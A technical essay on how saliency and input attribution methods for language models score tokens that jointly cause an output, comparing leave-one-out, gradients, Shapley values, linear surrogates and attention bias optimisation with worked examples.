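# How saliency methods attribute an output that several input tokens cause together

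## When several tokens cause one output

A saliency method, or input attribution method, scores each piece of a language model's prompt by how much it influenced a chosen output. Software usually shows the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the text that is darker where the score is higher. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt engineering, model interpretability and attributing behaviour among the uses of saliency maps. In each use, someone looks at the dark words and concludes that they produced the answer.

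The conclusion is safe enough when each word contributes independently, but words often interact. A model may need two words together, either of two words may be enough alone, or one word may reverse the effect of another. A map with one number per word has no obvious way to show these interactions.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The invented place name "Hagazin", from Zhang and colleagues' test prompts, consists of four tokens: "H", "ag", "az" and "in". None of the four names the place on its own, so even a single word can get its meaning from several tokens together.

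Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a longer answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. To compute the next-token probabilities, the model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

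Most current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers in which every token has a vector of numbers and every layer adds something to that vector. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and feed-forward networks then transform each position by itself. An attention head at position i compares a query vector q_i with a key vector k_j for each token j at or before that position:

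L(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors and L(i, j) is the attention logit. A softmax over all the tokens j turns the attention logits into attention weights, and the head collects information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Attention logits are different from output logits, which the model computes at the very end and which determine which token it is likely to produce.

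An attention bias is a number b_j added to the attention logit of token j. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the bias multiplies the token's contribution by exp(b_j) before normalization. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) builds such a bias into the model itself and interprets it as a positive gate on each token. The weights sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the others' weights. For example, if a head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each, a bias of 1.1 on one of them roughly triples its exponential and changes the weights to about 0.75 and 0.25.

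Most of the computation in a transformer is non-additive. Attention weights multiply the information taken from each token, the softmax divides by a sum over every token, and the feed-forward networks apply a non-linear function to their input. The effects of two tokens on the output may happen to add up, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Masking and the value function

The most direct way to find out what a token does is to remove it and run the model again. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest version, leave-one-out, which removes the token at position i and treats the drop in the output's probability as that token's importance. The output being explained is called the target, and it is usually the probability or logit of one generated token.

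An experimenter can mask several tokens at once. For any set S of tokens, let the value function v(S) be the value of the target when the prompt keeps the tokens in S and the experimenter masks the rest. It gives the target's value on the original prompt when S contains every token, and the value with nothing informative left when S is empty. Papers differ in their notation. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), for example, first introduces S as the set of masked tokens, which is the complement of S as defined here.

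The value function contains far more information than any saliency map. Kang and colleagues' running example, "Her acting never fails to impress", has six words, so it has 2⁶ = 64 masked versions, counting the full sentence and the blank one. The value function has a value for each version, while a saliency map has six scores. A 1,000-token prompt has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masked versions, more than anyone could ever run, but its saliency map has only 1,000 scores. Every saliency method therefore has to leave out some information, so it is useful to know what a given method discards.

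The values also depend on how the experimenter removes a token. Deleting it, replacing it with a neutral token, and blocking the model's attention to it may each affect the model's output differently. Ferrando and colleagues warn that masked inputs can be so unrealistic that the model's predictions on them fall outside its normal behaviour. This risk is greatest when the set S is small, because little natural text remains, and those are the prompts that show what a token does alone.

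Whether two tokens appear to interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Two tokens might each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else), so that their effects are additive on that scale. If the log-odds start at −4, the probabilities are 0.02 with neither token, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, and the tokens seem to work mainly in combination. If the log-odds start at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the second token seems almost unnecessary. A claim that two tokens interact should therefore state the scale, since the tokens add the same amount to the log-odds in both cases.

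### Three patterns of joint cause

For two tokens, with the rest of the prompt left in place, the value function has only four entries. These are enough to separate the cases that matter. In an additive pair, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting that sum:

interaction = v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(no token)

| Pair | v(no token) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Interaction |
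|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reversing | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

All four rows begin at 0 for the blank prompt and end at 1 for the full prompt, so they differ only in the output each token produces without the other. The numbers are idealised, and real models give values in between.

A film review that praises the plot in one sentence and the music in another can illustrate the additive row. Each compliment might raise the classifier's positive score by about the same amount whether or not the other is there, in which case two scores of 0.5 describe their effects completely.

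Complementary causes produce the output only together, like a logical AND. The standard example in transformers is induction, where the model has seen token A followed by B, meets A again, and predicts B. If "Tamsin Orlov" occurs early in a story and the text later stops after "Tamsin", the likely next token is "Orlov". *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) describes how attention heads in the small model GPT-2 do this. An early head copies the identity of the first A to B's position, where it serves as a key. A later head at the second A finds that key and copies B's identity forward. The mechanism fails if any of the three tokens is missing, because the first A supplies the key, the second A is needed to look it up, and B is the token copied. If B stays fixed and the two occurrences of A are tokens 1 and 2, this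 gives the complementary row of the table.

Huang and Hahn's attribution method, which explains an internal activation rather than the next token, computes gradients while holding all attention weights at their values from the original run. They note that on "A B ... A" this would highlight only B, although all three tokens play a role. The method emphasises what the attention heads move and ignores how the heads came to attend to the right place. They chose to hold the weights fixed because the resulting maps looked more plausible to them, but this choice can remove two of the three causes from the map.

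The password prompts of Zhang and colleagues have a similar structure but are longer. A sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text says that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", and a question at the end asks for the password. The model needs both the sentence and the question to output "Yin".

Redundant causes are each sufficient alone, like the inputs to a logical OR. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, give the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is removed, the model can guess the missing character from the other word. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a low score, and Chang and colleagues expect "his" to score highest, even though the story is about the doctor and the patient. They use the example as an argument and report no measured probabilities for it. Removing either word would probably have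 some effect on a real model. A document that states the same password twice is a clearer case. A model asked for the password can still answer if either copy is masked, but not if both are.

With reversing causes, the joint effect has the opposite sign to the separate effects. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each sound negative but together make a compliment. Kang and colleagues take the positive logit of a sentiment classifier as their target, and they report that masking "never" flips the classification from positive to negative. This gives the signs of two entries in the reversing row, the value with "fails" alone and the value with both words. The other two entries are idealised, because natural sentences rarely fit one row exactly. With both words masked, "impress" may well keep the score above zero. With only "fails" masked, the remaining "never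 ... to impress" is so close to a stock phrase that a good model could infer the missing word, which would mix some redundancy with the reversal.

### Several input tokens or several output tokens

"Multi-token attribution" can mean explaining an output that several input tokens jointly cause, as in the table above, or explaining all the tokens in an output that is several tokens long.

Zhang and colleagues' multi-token test addresses the problem of long outputs. The hidden message contains a password of several tokens, and the saliency method has to account for each one. Their own method, attention bias optimisation, learns one attention bias per input token and uses the biases as scores. It does best on this test, and they take the result as support for using it in applications "where multiple tokens frequently contribute jointly to model decisions". The test doesn't support that conclusion.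 A longer password doesn't make the model depend on combinations of input tokens any more than a one-token password does, because the model copies each output token from its own part of the message.

The two problems can also occur together. Chang and colleagues ask which input tokens jointly shaped a complete generated text, and they use the probability of the whole sequence as the target. For generated text, Kang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the perplexity, which measures how probable the original output is, adjusted for its length. Both targets are single numbers, so v(S) keeps its meaning and the same four rows can occur, but neither target determines how the input causes combine.

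### What an attribution would have to contain

When tokens cause an output jointly, what a good attribution should contain depends partly on what the reader wants to do with it. To prevent the output, the reader can mask either token of a complementary pair but must mask both tokens of a redundant pair. To shorten the prompt and keep the output, the reader must keep both complementary tokens but can remove one of the redundant tokens. Removing one token of a reversing pair produces the opposite output, not just a weaker one. In all these cases, two equal scores would fairly describe how the tokens share the credit, but the reader couldn't tell from them which edit to make.

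Once v(no token) is known, each row has three remaining entries, but a first-order method describes them with only two numbers because it returns one score per token and none for pairs. Two numbers are enough for the additive pair, whose third entry follows from the other two. For the other rows, a method has to leave something out or fold it into the single-token scores, and methods differ in how they do this. Shapley values, for instance, average a token's contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Scores for every pair would supply the missing number for two tokens, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and the induction pattern involves three tokens.

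It is hard to say whether learning one bias per token does better than this. Attention bias optimisation adjusts all its biases at once, so it can raise those of two complementary tokens together, even where testing each token alone would show no effect. But it still returns only one number per token. Zhang and colleagues list token interactions among the reasons why saliency methods, including their own, still have much room for improvement.

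## What methods with one score per token report

First-order methods differ in which masked prompts they compare. Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with prompts that lack one token. Other methods average over many versions of the prompt, including some with most of the text removed. The choice of prompts doesn't affect the scores for an additive pair, but it determines them for complementary, redundant and reversing pairs.

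### Leave-one-out and gradients

The leave-one-out score of token i is

score(i) = v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except i)

Masking either token of the complementary pair alone lowers the target from 1 to 0, so each token scores 1. Masking either token of the redundant pair alone leaves the target at 1, so each scores 0. Masking either token of the reversing pair alone lowers the target from 1 to −1, so each scores 2.

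Each score correctly predicts the effect of removing only that token. Adding the scores to predict the effect of removing both tokens gives drops of 2, 0 and 4, but the true drop is 1 in every row. The zeros cause the most trouble in practice, because an irrelevant token also scores 0. If a prompt contains a password twice, someone who shortens it by deleting every sentence with a zero score could delete both copies.

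Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model for every token. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers approximations that take less compute, including one that calculates the scores with a smaller model. It finds that the smaller this model is, the less faithful its scores are to the original model's.

Gradients take even less computation, since one backward pass through the model gives the scores of all tokens. The model turns each token i into a vector e_i, its embedding, and the gradient g_i contains the rate at which the target changes as each number in e_i changes. Because g_i is a vector, the method has to reduce it to one number, either by taking its length ‖g_i‖ or by taking the dot product e_i · g_i. The product, known as gradient times input, estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the rate of change stayed constant.

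*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) generalises the gradient length to the score ‖vᵀJ_i‖. Here J_i is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final hidden state with respect to e_i, and the vector v (unrelated to the value function) selects the aspect of the output to explain. The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one target token, so its score is the length of that logit's gradient. The Fisher Scope uses the direction along which the whole next-token distribution changes fastest, and the Temperature Scope uses the direction that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. These scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a token lowers the target.

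The tables of the previous section have no gradients, because a token is either present or absent. The usual way to fill in the values between is the multilinear extension. Let token 1 stay in the prompt with probability x₁ and token 2 with probability x₂, independently, and let f(x₁, x₂) be the average value of the target:

f(x₁, x₂) = v(no token)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + v(1)x₁(1 − x₂) + v(2)(1 − x₁)x₂ + v(both)x₁x₂

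The slope of f in the direction of x₁ is the average effect of adding token 1, given how often token 2 is there.

| Pair | f(x₁, x₂) | Slope for token 1 | At x₂ = 0 | At x₂ = ½ | At x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Complementary | x₁x₂ | x₂ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Redundant | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 − x₂ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Reversing | −x₁ − x₂ + 3x₁x₂ | −1 + 3x₂ | −1 | ½ | 2 |

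The last column gives the gradient at the full prompt, which matches leave-one-out because f is linear in each variable. Gradient times input gives the same numbers, since every input is 1. In a real model the match is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding and removing a word is a large change.

### Averages from the blank prompt to the full one

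Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It starts from a baseline input b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slope along the way. In the formula that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, here written for a single baseline, the score of feature i is

IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

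On the multilinear extension with the blank prompt as the baseline, both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. The complementary pair gives ∫α dα = ½, the redundant pair gives ∫(1 − α) dα = ½, and the reversing pair gives ∫(−1 + 3α) dα = −1 + 3/2 = ½. The additive pair also gives ½, so all four rows have the same scores.

The Shapley value leads to the same result by counting orders. With n tokens, it is

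φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the size of S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Two tokens can arrive in only two orders. A complementary token adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. A redundant token adds 1 and then 0, and a reversing token adds −1 and then 2. The average is ½ each time.

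The agreement with integrated gradients also holds for larger groups of tokens. If every other token is independently present with probability α, a particular set S of them occurs with probability α^|S|(1 − α)^(n−1−|S|). Averaging this over α from 0 to 1 gives the weight of S in the Shapley formula. On a real language model the two methods can still disagree, because integrated gradients passes through blends of embeddings that correspond to no text.

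Refining the averaging would not help with these rows. Both methods are complete, which means their scores add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and the baseline. That difference is 1 in every row. The two tokens in each row are also interchangeable, so any method that treats interchangeable tokens alike must give them the same score. Each token therefore scores ½, whatever the other two entries are.

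*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts the Shapley value to generated text. It runs the model on subsets of the prompt and defines v(S) as the similarity between the model's response to S and its response to the full prompt. It measures similarity with TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. A token's score is the average similarity over the sampled subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. Over all four subsets of a two-token prompt, this score equals the Shapley value, but in longer prompts the two methods weight the subsets differently. If the model needs three tokens together, the Shapley value of each is ⅓, while the difference of averages over all eight subsets is ¼.

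TokenSHAP's scores also depend on which prompts it samples. It always runs the prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random selection of others. Without those others, it ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does with the same similarity measure, because each score then depends only on how much the response changes when that token is removed.

TokenSHAP's value function would also hide some reversals. "The review is positive" and "The review is negative" share most of their words, so their similarity is fairly high although the answer has flipped. Horovicz and Goldshmidt claim that their scores capture the interdependence between tokens, but they also list additivity among their limitations. The scores depend on interactions, because every subset enters the averages, but nobody can recover the interactions from the scores. Their main experiment inserts random words into prompts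 and checks whether these words score lower than the original ones. The gap in mean importance is 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random scores. This test for irrelevant words has little bearing on joint causes.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values, but of a different function. It stores every context token together with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token of the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the text before that token, and predicts the next token by a vote among these entries. The value of a set S is 1 if the vote among the entries in S gives the right token, and 0 otherwise. Because the vote is simple, all the Shapley values can be computed in time proportional to the square of the context length.

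The drawback is that a context token can raise v(S) only if it is identical to the response token. In the induction example from the previous section, where an early "Tamsin Orlov" leads the model to complete a later "Tamsin", only "Orlov" can get a positive score. The early "Tamsin" helps to find the entry for "Orlov" because it is part of the preceding text stored with that entry, but removing the entry for "Tamsin" from S leaves that text unchanged. The method can handle simple redundancy, since two copies of a password could share the credit, but it cannot credit a complementary token that the model uses without copying.

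### Linear surrogates

A surrogate is a simple function that imitates the model on masked prompts. A linear surrogate has the form

prediction = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

where x_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked, and the weights w_i serve as the scores. LIME, an early and widely used method of this kind, fits a linear function to altered inputs close to the original one.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to documents in a prompt. It divides them into units called sources, which are usually sentences. It draws random masks that keep each source with probability ½, and computes the probability p of the original response under each mask. It then converts p to log-odds and fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero. The conversion to log-odds can itself remove an interaction, as in the example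 in the previous section.

Two further design choices limit which interactions can affect ContextCite's scores. ContextCite never masks the query, so a question and the passage that answers it no longer form a complementary pair, and the passage appears as a single necessary cause. It also keeps or removes whole sentences, which rules out interactions within a sentence, such as "never" reversing "fails", but not interactions between sentences.

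With uniform masks, the best-fitting weight of a token is the average value of the target with the token present, minus the average with it absent. For token 1 of a pair this is

w₁ = ½[v(1) + v(both)] − ½[v(no token) + v(2)]

The complementary pair gives ½(0 + 1) − ½(0 + 0) = ½, the redundant pair gives ½(1 + 1) − ½(0 + 1) = ½, and the reversing pair gives ½(−1 + 1) − ½(0 − 1) = ½. These are the slopes at x₂ = ½ in the table above. LASSO would shrink all three by the same amount, so it wouldn't distinguish the pairs either.

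If the masks instead keep each token with probability 0.9, the slopes at x₂ = 0.9 apply, and the weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 1.7. These are close to the leave-one-out scores because most masks remove few tokens. LIME's scores also move toward leave-one-out the more it concentrates on nearly complete prompts. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, which holds with uniform masks only if the sources don't interact much. For the redundant pair, ContextCite's weight would be ½ before shrinkage, while leave-one-out gives 0.

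Fitting a surrogate from scratch for each answer takes dozens of runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move this cost to a training stage. Their method, AT2, computes the score of source i from the attention weights of a single run:

score(i) = Σ θ_h · A_h(i)

The sum covers all the attention heads in the model. A_h(i) is the attention that head h pays to source i, averaged over the generated tokens, and θ_h is a learned weight for that head. To learn these weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues run the model with 32 random masks on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs, and choose the θ that maximizes the correlation between the summed scores of the unmasked sources and the log-odds of the response. AT2 applies the same θ to every new prompt.

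Both methods predict the effect of a mask by adding up one number per source. AT2's scores depend on the whole prompt because the attention weights do, but its prediction for a masked prompt is still a sum. Even with perfect training on the three pairs, AT2 would give the two tokens equal scores in every row.

### How much a linear surrogate can explain

The weights don't distinguish the rows, but the quality of the fit partly does. R² is the share of the target's variance across masks that the surrogate predicts, with 1 for a perfect fit. For the complementary pair the best intercept is −¼, which gives these predictions:

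| Tokens kept | Target | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| Token 1 | 0 | +¼ | −¼ |
| Token 2 | 0 | +¼ | −¼ |
| Both | 1 | +¾ | +¼ |

The squared errors add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The target's mean is 1/4, and its squared deviations from the mean add up to 3 × 1/16 + 9/16 = 3/4, so R² = 1 − (1/4)/(3/4) = 2/3. The redundant pair has errors of the same size with opposite signs, so its R² is also 2/3. In the reversing pair, every error has size 3/4, and the squared errors add up to 9/4. The squared deviations add up to 11/4, so R² is 2/11, or about 0.18.

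In general, two weights of ½ explain a variance of 1/8, and an interaction of size I leaves I²/16 unexplained. This gives

R² = 2 / (2 + I²)

for any pair with these weights. The sign of I disappears when squared, so R² can't separate complementary from redundant causes. It does show that something is missing, provided that whoever uses the method reports it along with the scores.

Larger groups are harder to fit. Suppose the model needs k tokens together, so that v is 1 on one of the 2^k masks and 0 on the rest. The variance of v is (1/2^k)(1 − 1/2^k). With token i present v averages 1/2^(k−1), and without it 0, so each weight is 1/2^(k−1). A weight w explains a variance of w²/4, because an on/off variable with equal odds has variance ¼. The k tokens together therefore explain k/4^k, and dividing by the variance of v gives

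R² = k / (2^k − 1)

| Tokens that the model needs together | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Surrogate weight | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

A group of k redundant tokens has the same Shapley values, surrogate weights and R² as a group of k tokens that are all needed, but its leave-one-out scores are 0. For groups larger than two, the scores depend a good deal on the method. In the bottom row, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of 32 random masks keeps all ten tokens. If none does, every target is 0 and the surrogate gives all ten tokens a weight of zero, although removing any one of them from the full prompt would destroy the answer.

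These R² values hold only for uniform masks, and a reported R² is hard to interpret without the masking rate. If the masks keep each token with probability 0.9, R² is 0.95 for the complementary pair and 0.18 for the redundant pair, since such masks rarely remove both copies.

### Two theoretical limits

The three pairs are hand-made examples, so they don't show whether first-order scores fail more generally. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, satisfy both conditions.

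The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the current input, for example whether its output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. It assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions. Under these assumptions, for any test based on the scores,

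specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

in the worst case over models. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. A coin flip also reaches a sum of 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x can then give the score any value without affecting the model's behaviour near x. The theorem extends this construction to many features. The problem also occurs with less contrived functions. For the family f(x) = ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1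 more than a quarter of the time.

They also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, where the question was local, but on images every method was near chance.

It is less clear how far this result applies to prompts. The proof needs features that can change gradually. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a token that is either present or masked has only two. Strictly, then, the theorem covers small changes to embeddings, not the removal of words. The three pairs do show a similar failure with masks, since the Shapley value is ½ in all three while the effect of masking one token is 1, 0 or 2. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question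 first and then querying the model directly. In their example, checking with over 90 per cent sensitivity whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. With two tokens, four runs cover every combination of present and masked.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study a limit that fits masking directly. They take a list of scores, add up those of the deleted features, and compare the sum with the true drop in the output. The total deletion error is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible deletions. For the complementary pair, with scores a₁ and a₂, it is

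|1 − a₁| + |1 − a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|

which is never less than 1. The scores (1, 1), (1, 0) and (½, ½) all reach this minimum, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value are equally good by this measure and merely make their errors on different deletions.

You et al. prove lower bounds of this kind for products of any number of features. For the reverse test, which inserts features into a blank input, they prove one for sums of two overlapping products. They call such features correlated, but the proofs rely on the features being multiplied. They also report that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but this is a conjecture based on curves fitted to computed values for 2 to 20 features. The total covers all possible deletions, and their number doubles with every added feature. For a product of 20 features, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 over 2²⁰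 (about a million) deletions. That is an average of about 0.18 per deletion, somewhat less than the 0.25 for two features. The exponential total therefore doesn't mean that a typical prediction gets worse, although first-order scores still can't pass every deletion test for features that multiply.

They also show that scoring groups of features removes the error. If a function is a sum of m products, there exist at most m groups whose scores exactly predict the effect of every insertion and deletion. A single group with score 1 describes the complementary pair. The reversing pair needs three groups, with scores of −1 for each token and +3 for the two together. The +3 is the interaction in the earlier table. The theorem is most useful when m is small, because an arbitrary value function on n tokens can have up to 2^n products, and there could then be as many scores as masked prompts.

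### How well the scores rank tokens

Defenders of first-order methods can accept all this and reply that most people want a short list of the important tokens, quickly. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply ContextCite to a 98-sentence article about Antarctica. Two sentences account for most of a response about the weather there, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A surrogate fitted on just 32 masks predicts the outcomes well. They also find that usually only a few sentences are relevant, but they count a sentence as relevant only if removing it alone changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. If two sentences state the same fact, both could fail this test because the other remains, so the count is probably too low for documents with repeated information.

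AT2 stands out for how little computation it needs. Computing its scores takes less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model, while a surrogate fitted to the individual prompt needs at least 32 runs for similar quality. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with such surrogates, gradient lengths and average attention on documents and on a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts. AT2 consistently outperformed gradient lengths and average attention, and did about as well as surrogates fitted with many masks.

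They used two measures. One is the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between summed scores and actual probabilities over random masks. Neither requires a method to identify interactions. Removing both halves of a complementary pair causes the same drop as removing one, so a method can get the maximum result on the first measure without identifying the pair. On the idealised pairs, scores of ½ and ½ would give a rank correlation of 0.82 for complementary and redundant causes and 0.33 for reversing ones. A high correlation therefore suggests that strong reversals are uncommon in the test data, but complementary and redundant causes could still be common.

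Liu and colleagues report a similar success for gradients. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the correct token's log-probability into one figure, where more negative is better. One of their two datasets, LAMBADA, contains passages whose last word depends on clues scattered over several sentences, so joint causes seem likely there. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, random scores reach −0.26, gradient times input −1.28, and the Fisher and Temperature Scopes −1.32 each. Across six models and both datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons. The margins are often small compared with the improvement over random scores, so the simpler gradients already find most of the tokens that matter. The best Scope did clearly worse only on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it reached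 −1.20 and integrated gradients reached −1.34. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that their scores treat the model as linear around the current input.

How TokenShapley compares with ContextCite depends on the test. Xiao and colleagues first compared them on Natural Questions, where people had marked the passages that contain the answers. Their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were nearly the same, at 0.417 for TokenShapley and 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 masks. On news summaries, they measured how much the log-probability dropped after removing the sentences each method chose. ContextCite with 64 masks produced larger drops than TokenShapley, 1.38 versus 1.01 on Llama-3 and 1.48 versus 1.33 on Mistral. Matching words in the context works well for finding supporting text but is less reliable for identifying what the model used.

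A ranking can be enough even when causes are complementary. In HotpotQA, where each question requires information from two passages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to discard the lower-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than pruning with a surrogate fitted on 32 masks. The scores don't show that the two passages belong together, but pruning keeps both if they rank near the top. Pruning by score is riskier when passages repeat the same information. If ten passages state the same fact, the Shapley value of each is a tenth of the credit, and its weight in a surrogate is smaller still. All ten could then rank below a passage of minor importance, and pruning would remove the fact completely.

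## Attention bias optimisation: the method and its results

Attention bias optimisation (ABO) keeps all the text in the prompt and changes how strongly the model attends to each token, whereas the methods in the previous section remove text or estimate the effect of removing it. ABO searches for the changes in attention, or biases, that make a chosen output more probable, and scores each token by its final bias.

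### Three contradictory passwords

Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with a version of the Hagazin prompt whose hidden messages contradict each other. The first gives the password as "Yin", the second as "Vin" and the third as "Kin". The models consistently answered with whichever password came first.

The experimenters then added a positive bias to the attention logits of the second message's tokens and gradually increased it. The probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, that of "Yin" fell correspondingly, and the answer changed to "Vin". The biases in their plot run from 1 to 2. If these are additive, as in their formula, they multiply each token's contribution before normalisation by 2.7 to 7.4, so the 14% may already include some effect of the bias.

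*Format as a Prior* (2025) describes a similar intervention for models given two conflicting passages in different formats. The models often overlook one passage, and this is associated with uneven attention to the two. Balancing the attention makes the models more likely to use both.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if more attention to a token reliably makes an output more probable, the token must be salient for that output. This doesn't follow from their experiment, which shows that the second message can produce "Vin" once the model attends to it more, although it didn't determine the original answer, "Yin". A bias measures how the output would respond to extra attention, and that response could be strong even for a sentence the model ignored, if the sentence happens to support the same answer. Such a result would be useful for steering the model, but misleading about what the model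 relied on.

The opposite error is possible too, because some tokens matter without responding to extra attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a single bias of up to 2 to every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers of four small models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve on GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, seemed to get worse on LLaMA-3.2-3B, and changed in both directions on OPT-1.3B, with a net effect of about zero. But replacing the prepositions before a word with line breaks lowered the probability OPT-1.3B gave that word by about 0.09 on average. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute more through the information the model has stored at their positions than through the amount of attention they get. They confirmed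 the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the null results at longer distances are weaker evidence.

### One bias per token, all learned together

ABO gives each prompt token i one number α_i, which it adds to the attention logits of that token in every head and every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The method then looks for biases that minimise

L(α) = −log p(target | x, α) + λ Σ σ(α_i)

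Here x is the prompt, and p(target | x, α) is the probability of the target token with the biases in place. The first term decreases as the target becomes more probable. The second term penalises large biases using the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at a = 0. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At each step, the model runs on the whole prompt with the current biases, a backward pass computes the derivative of L with respect to every bias, and the optimiser updates them all. Each token has a single bias, but ABO doesn't test the tokens one at a time, so each bias depends on how the others have changed so far.

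Zhang and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter. The learning rate is typically 0.01 and decays after a fixed number of steps. The optimisation runs for at most 50 to 200 steps, depending on prompt length, and stops early if the target's probability converges. The penalty strength λ lies between 0.1 and 1, and the biases start at random values.

The derivatives show what makes a bias rise. Suppose a head gives weight A_k to the value vector v_k of each token k (the information it collects from that token), so that its output is o = Σ A_k v_k. Increasing the bias of token j changes this output at the rate

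∂o/∂α_j = A_j (v_j − o)

The change is large only if the head already attends to token j and that token's information differs from the average the head collects. The derivative of log p adds up these changes over all heads, layers and positions, each weighted by its effect on the target.

The penalty pushes each bias down. Its derivative is λσ(α)(1 − σ(α)), which equals λ/4 at a bias of zero, so a bias near zero rises only if raising it increases log p at a rate above λ/4, and otherwise it falls. This threshold is 0.025 for λ = 0.1 and 0.25 for λ = 1, so the choice of λ can decide whether a moderately useful token gains or loses attention. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose λ within this range.

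The target's starting probability also matters. The derivative of log p equals (1 − p) times the derivative of the log-odds. For the same effect on the log-odds, the first term's gradient is therefore only a fiftieth as large when the target's probability is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. The model already gives the right answer in the single-password tests, so high starting probabilities could be common there, although Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

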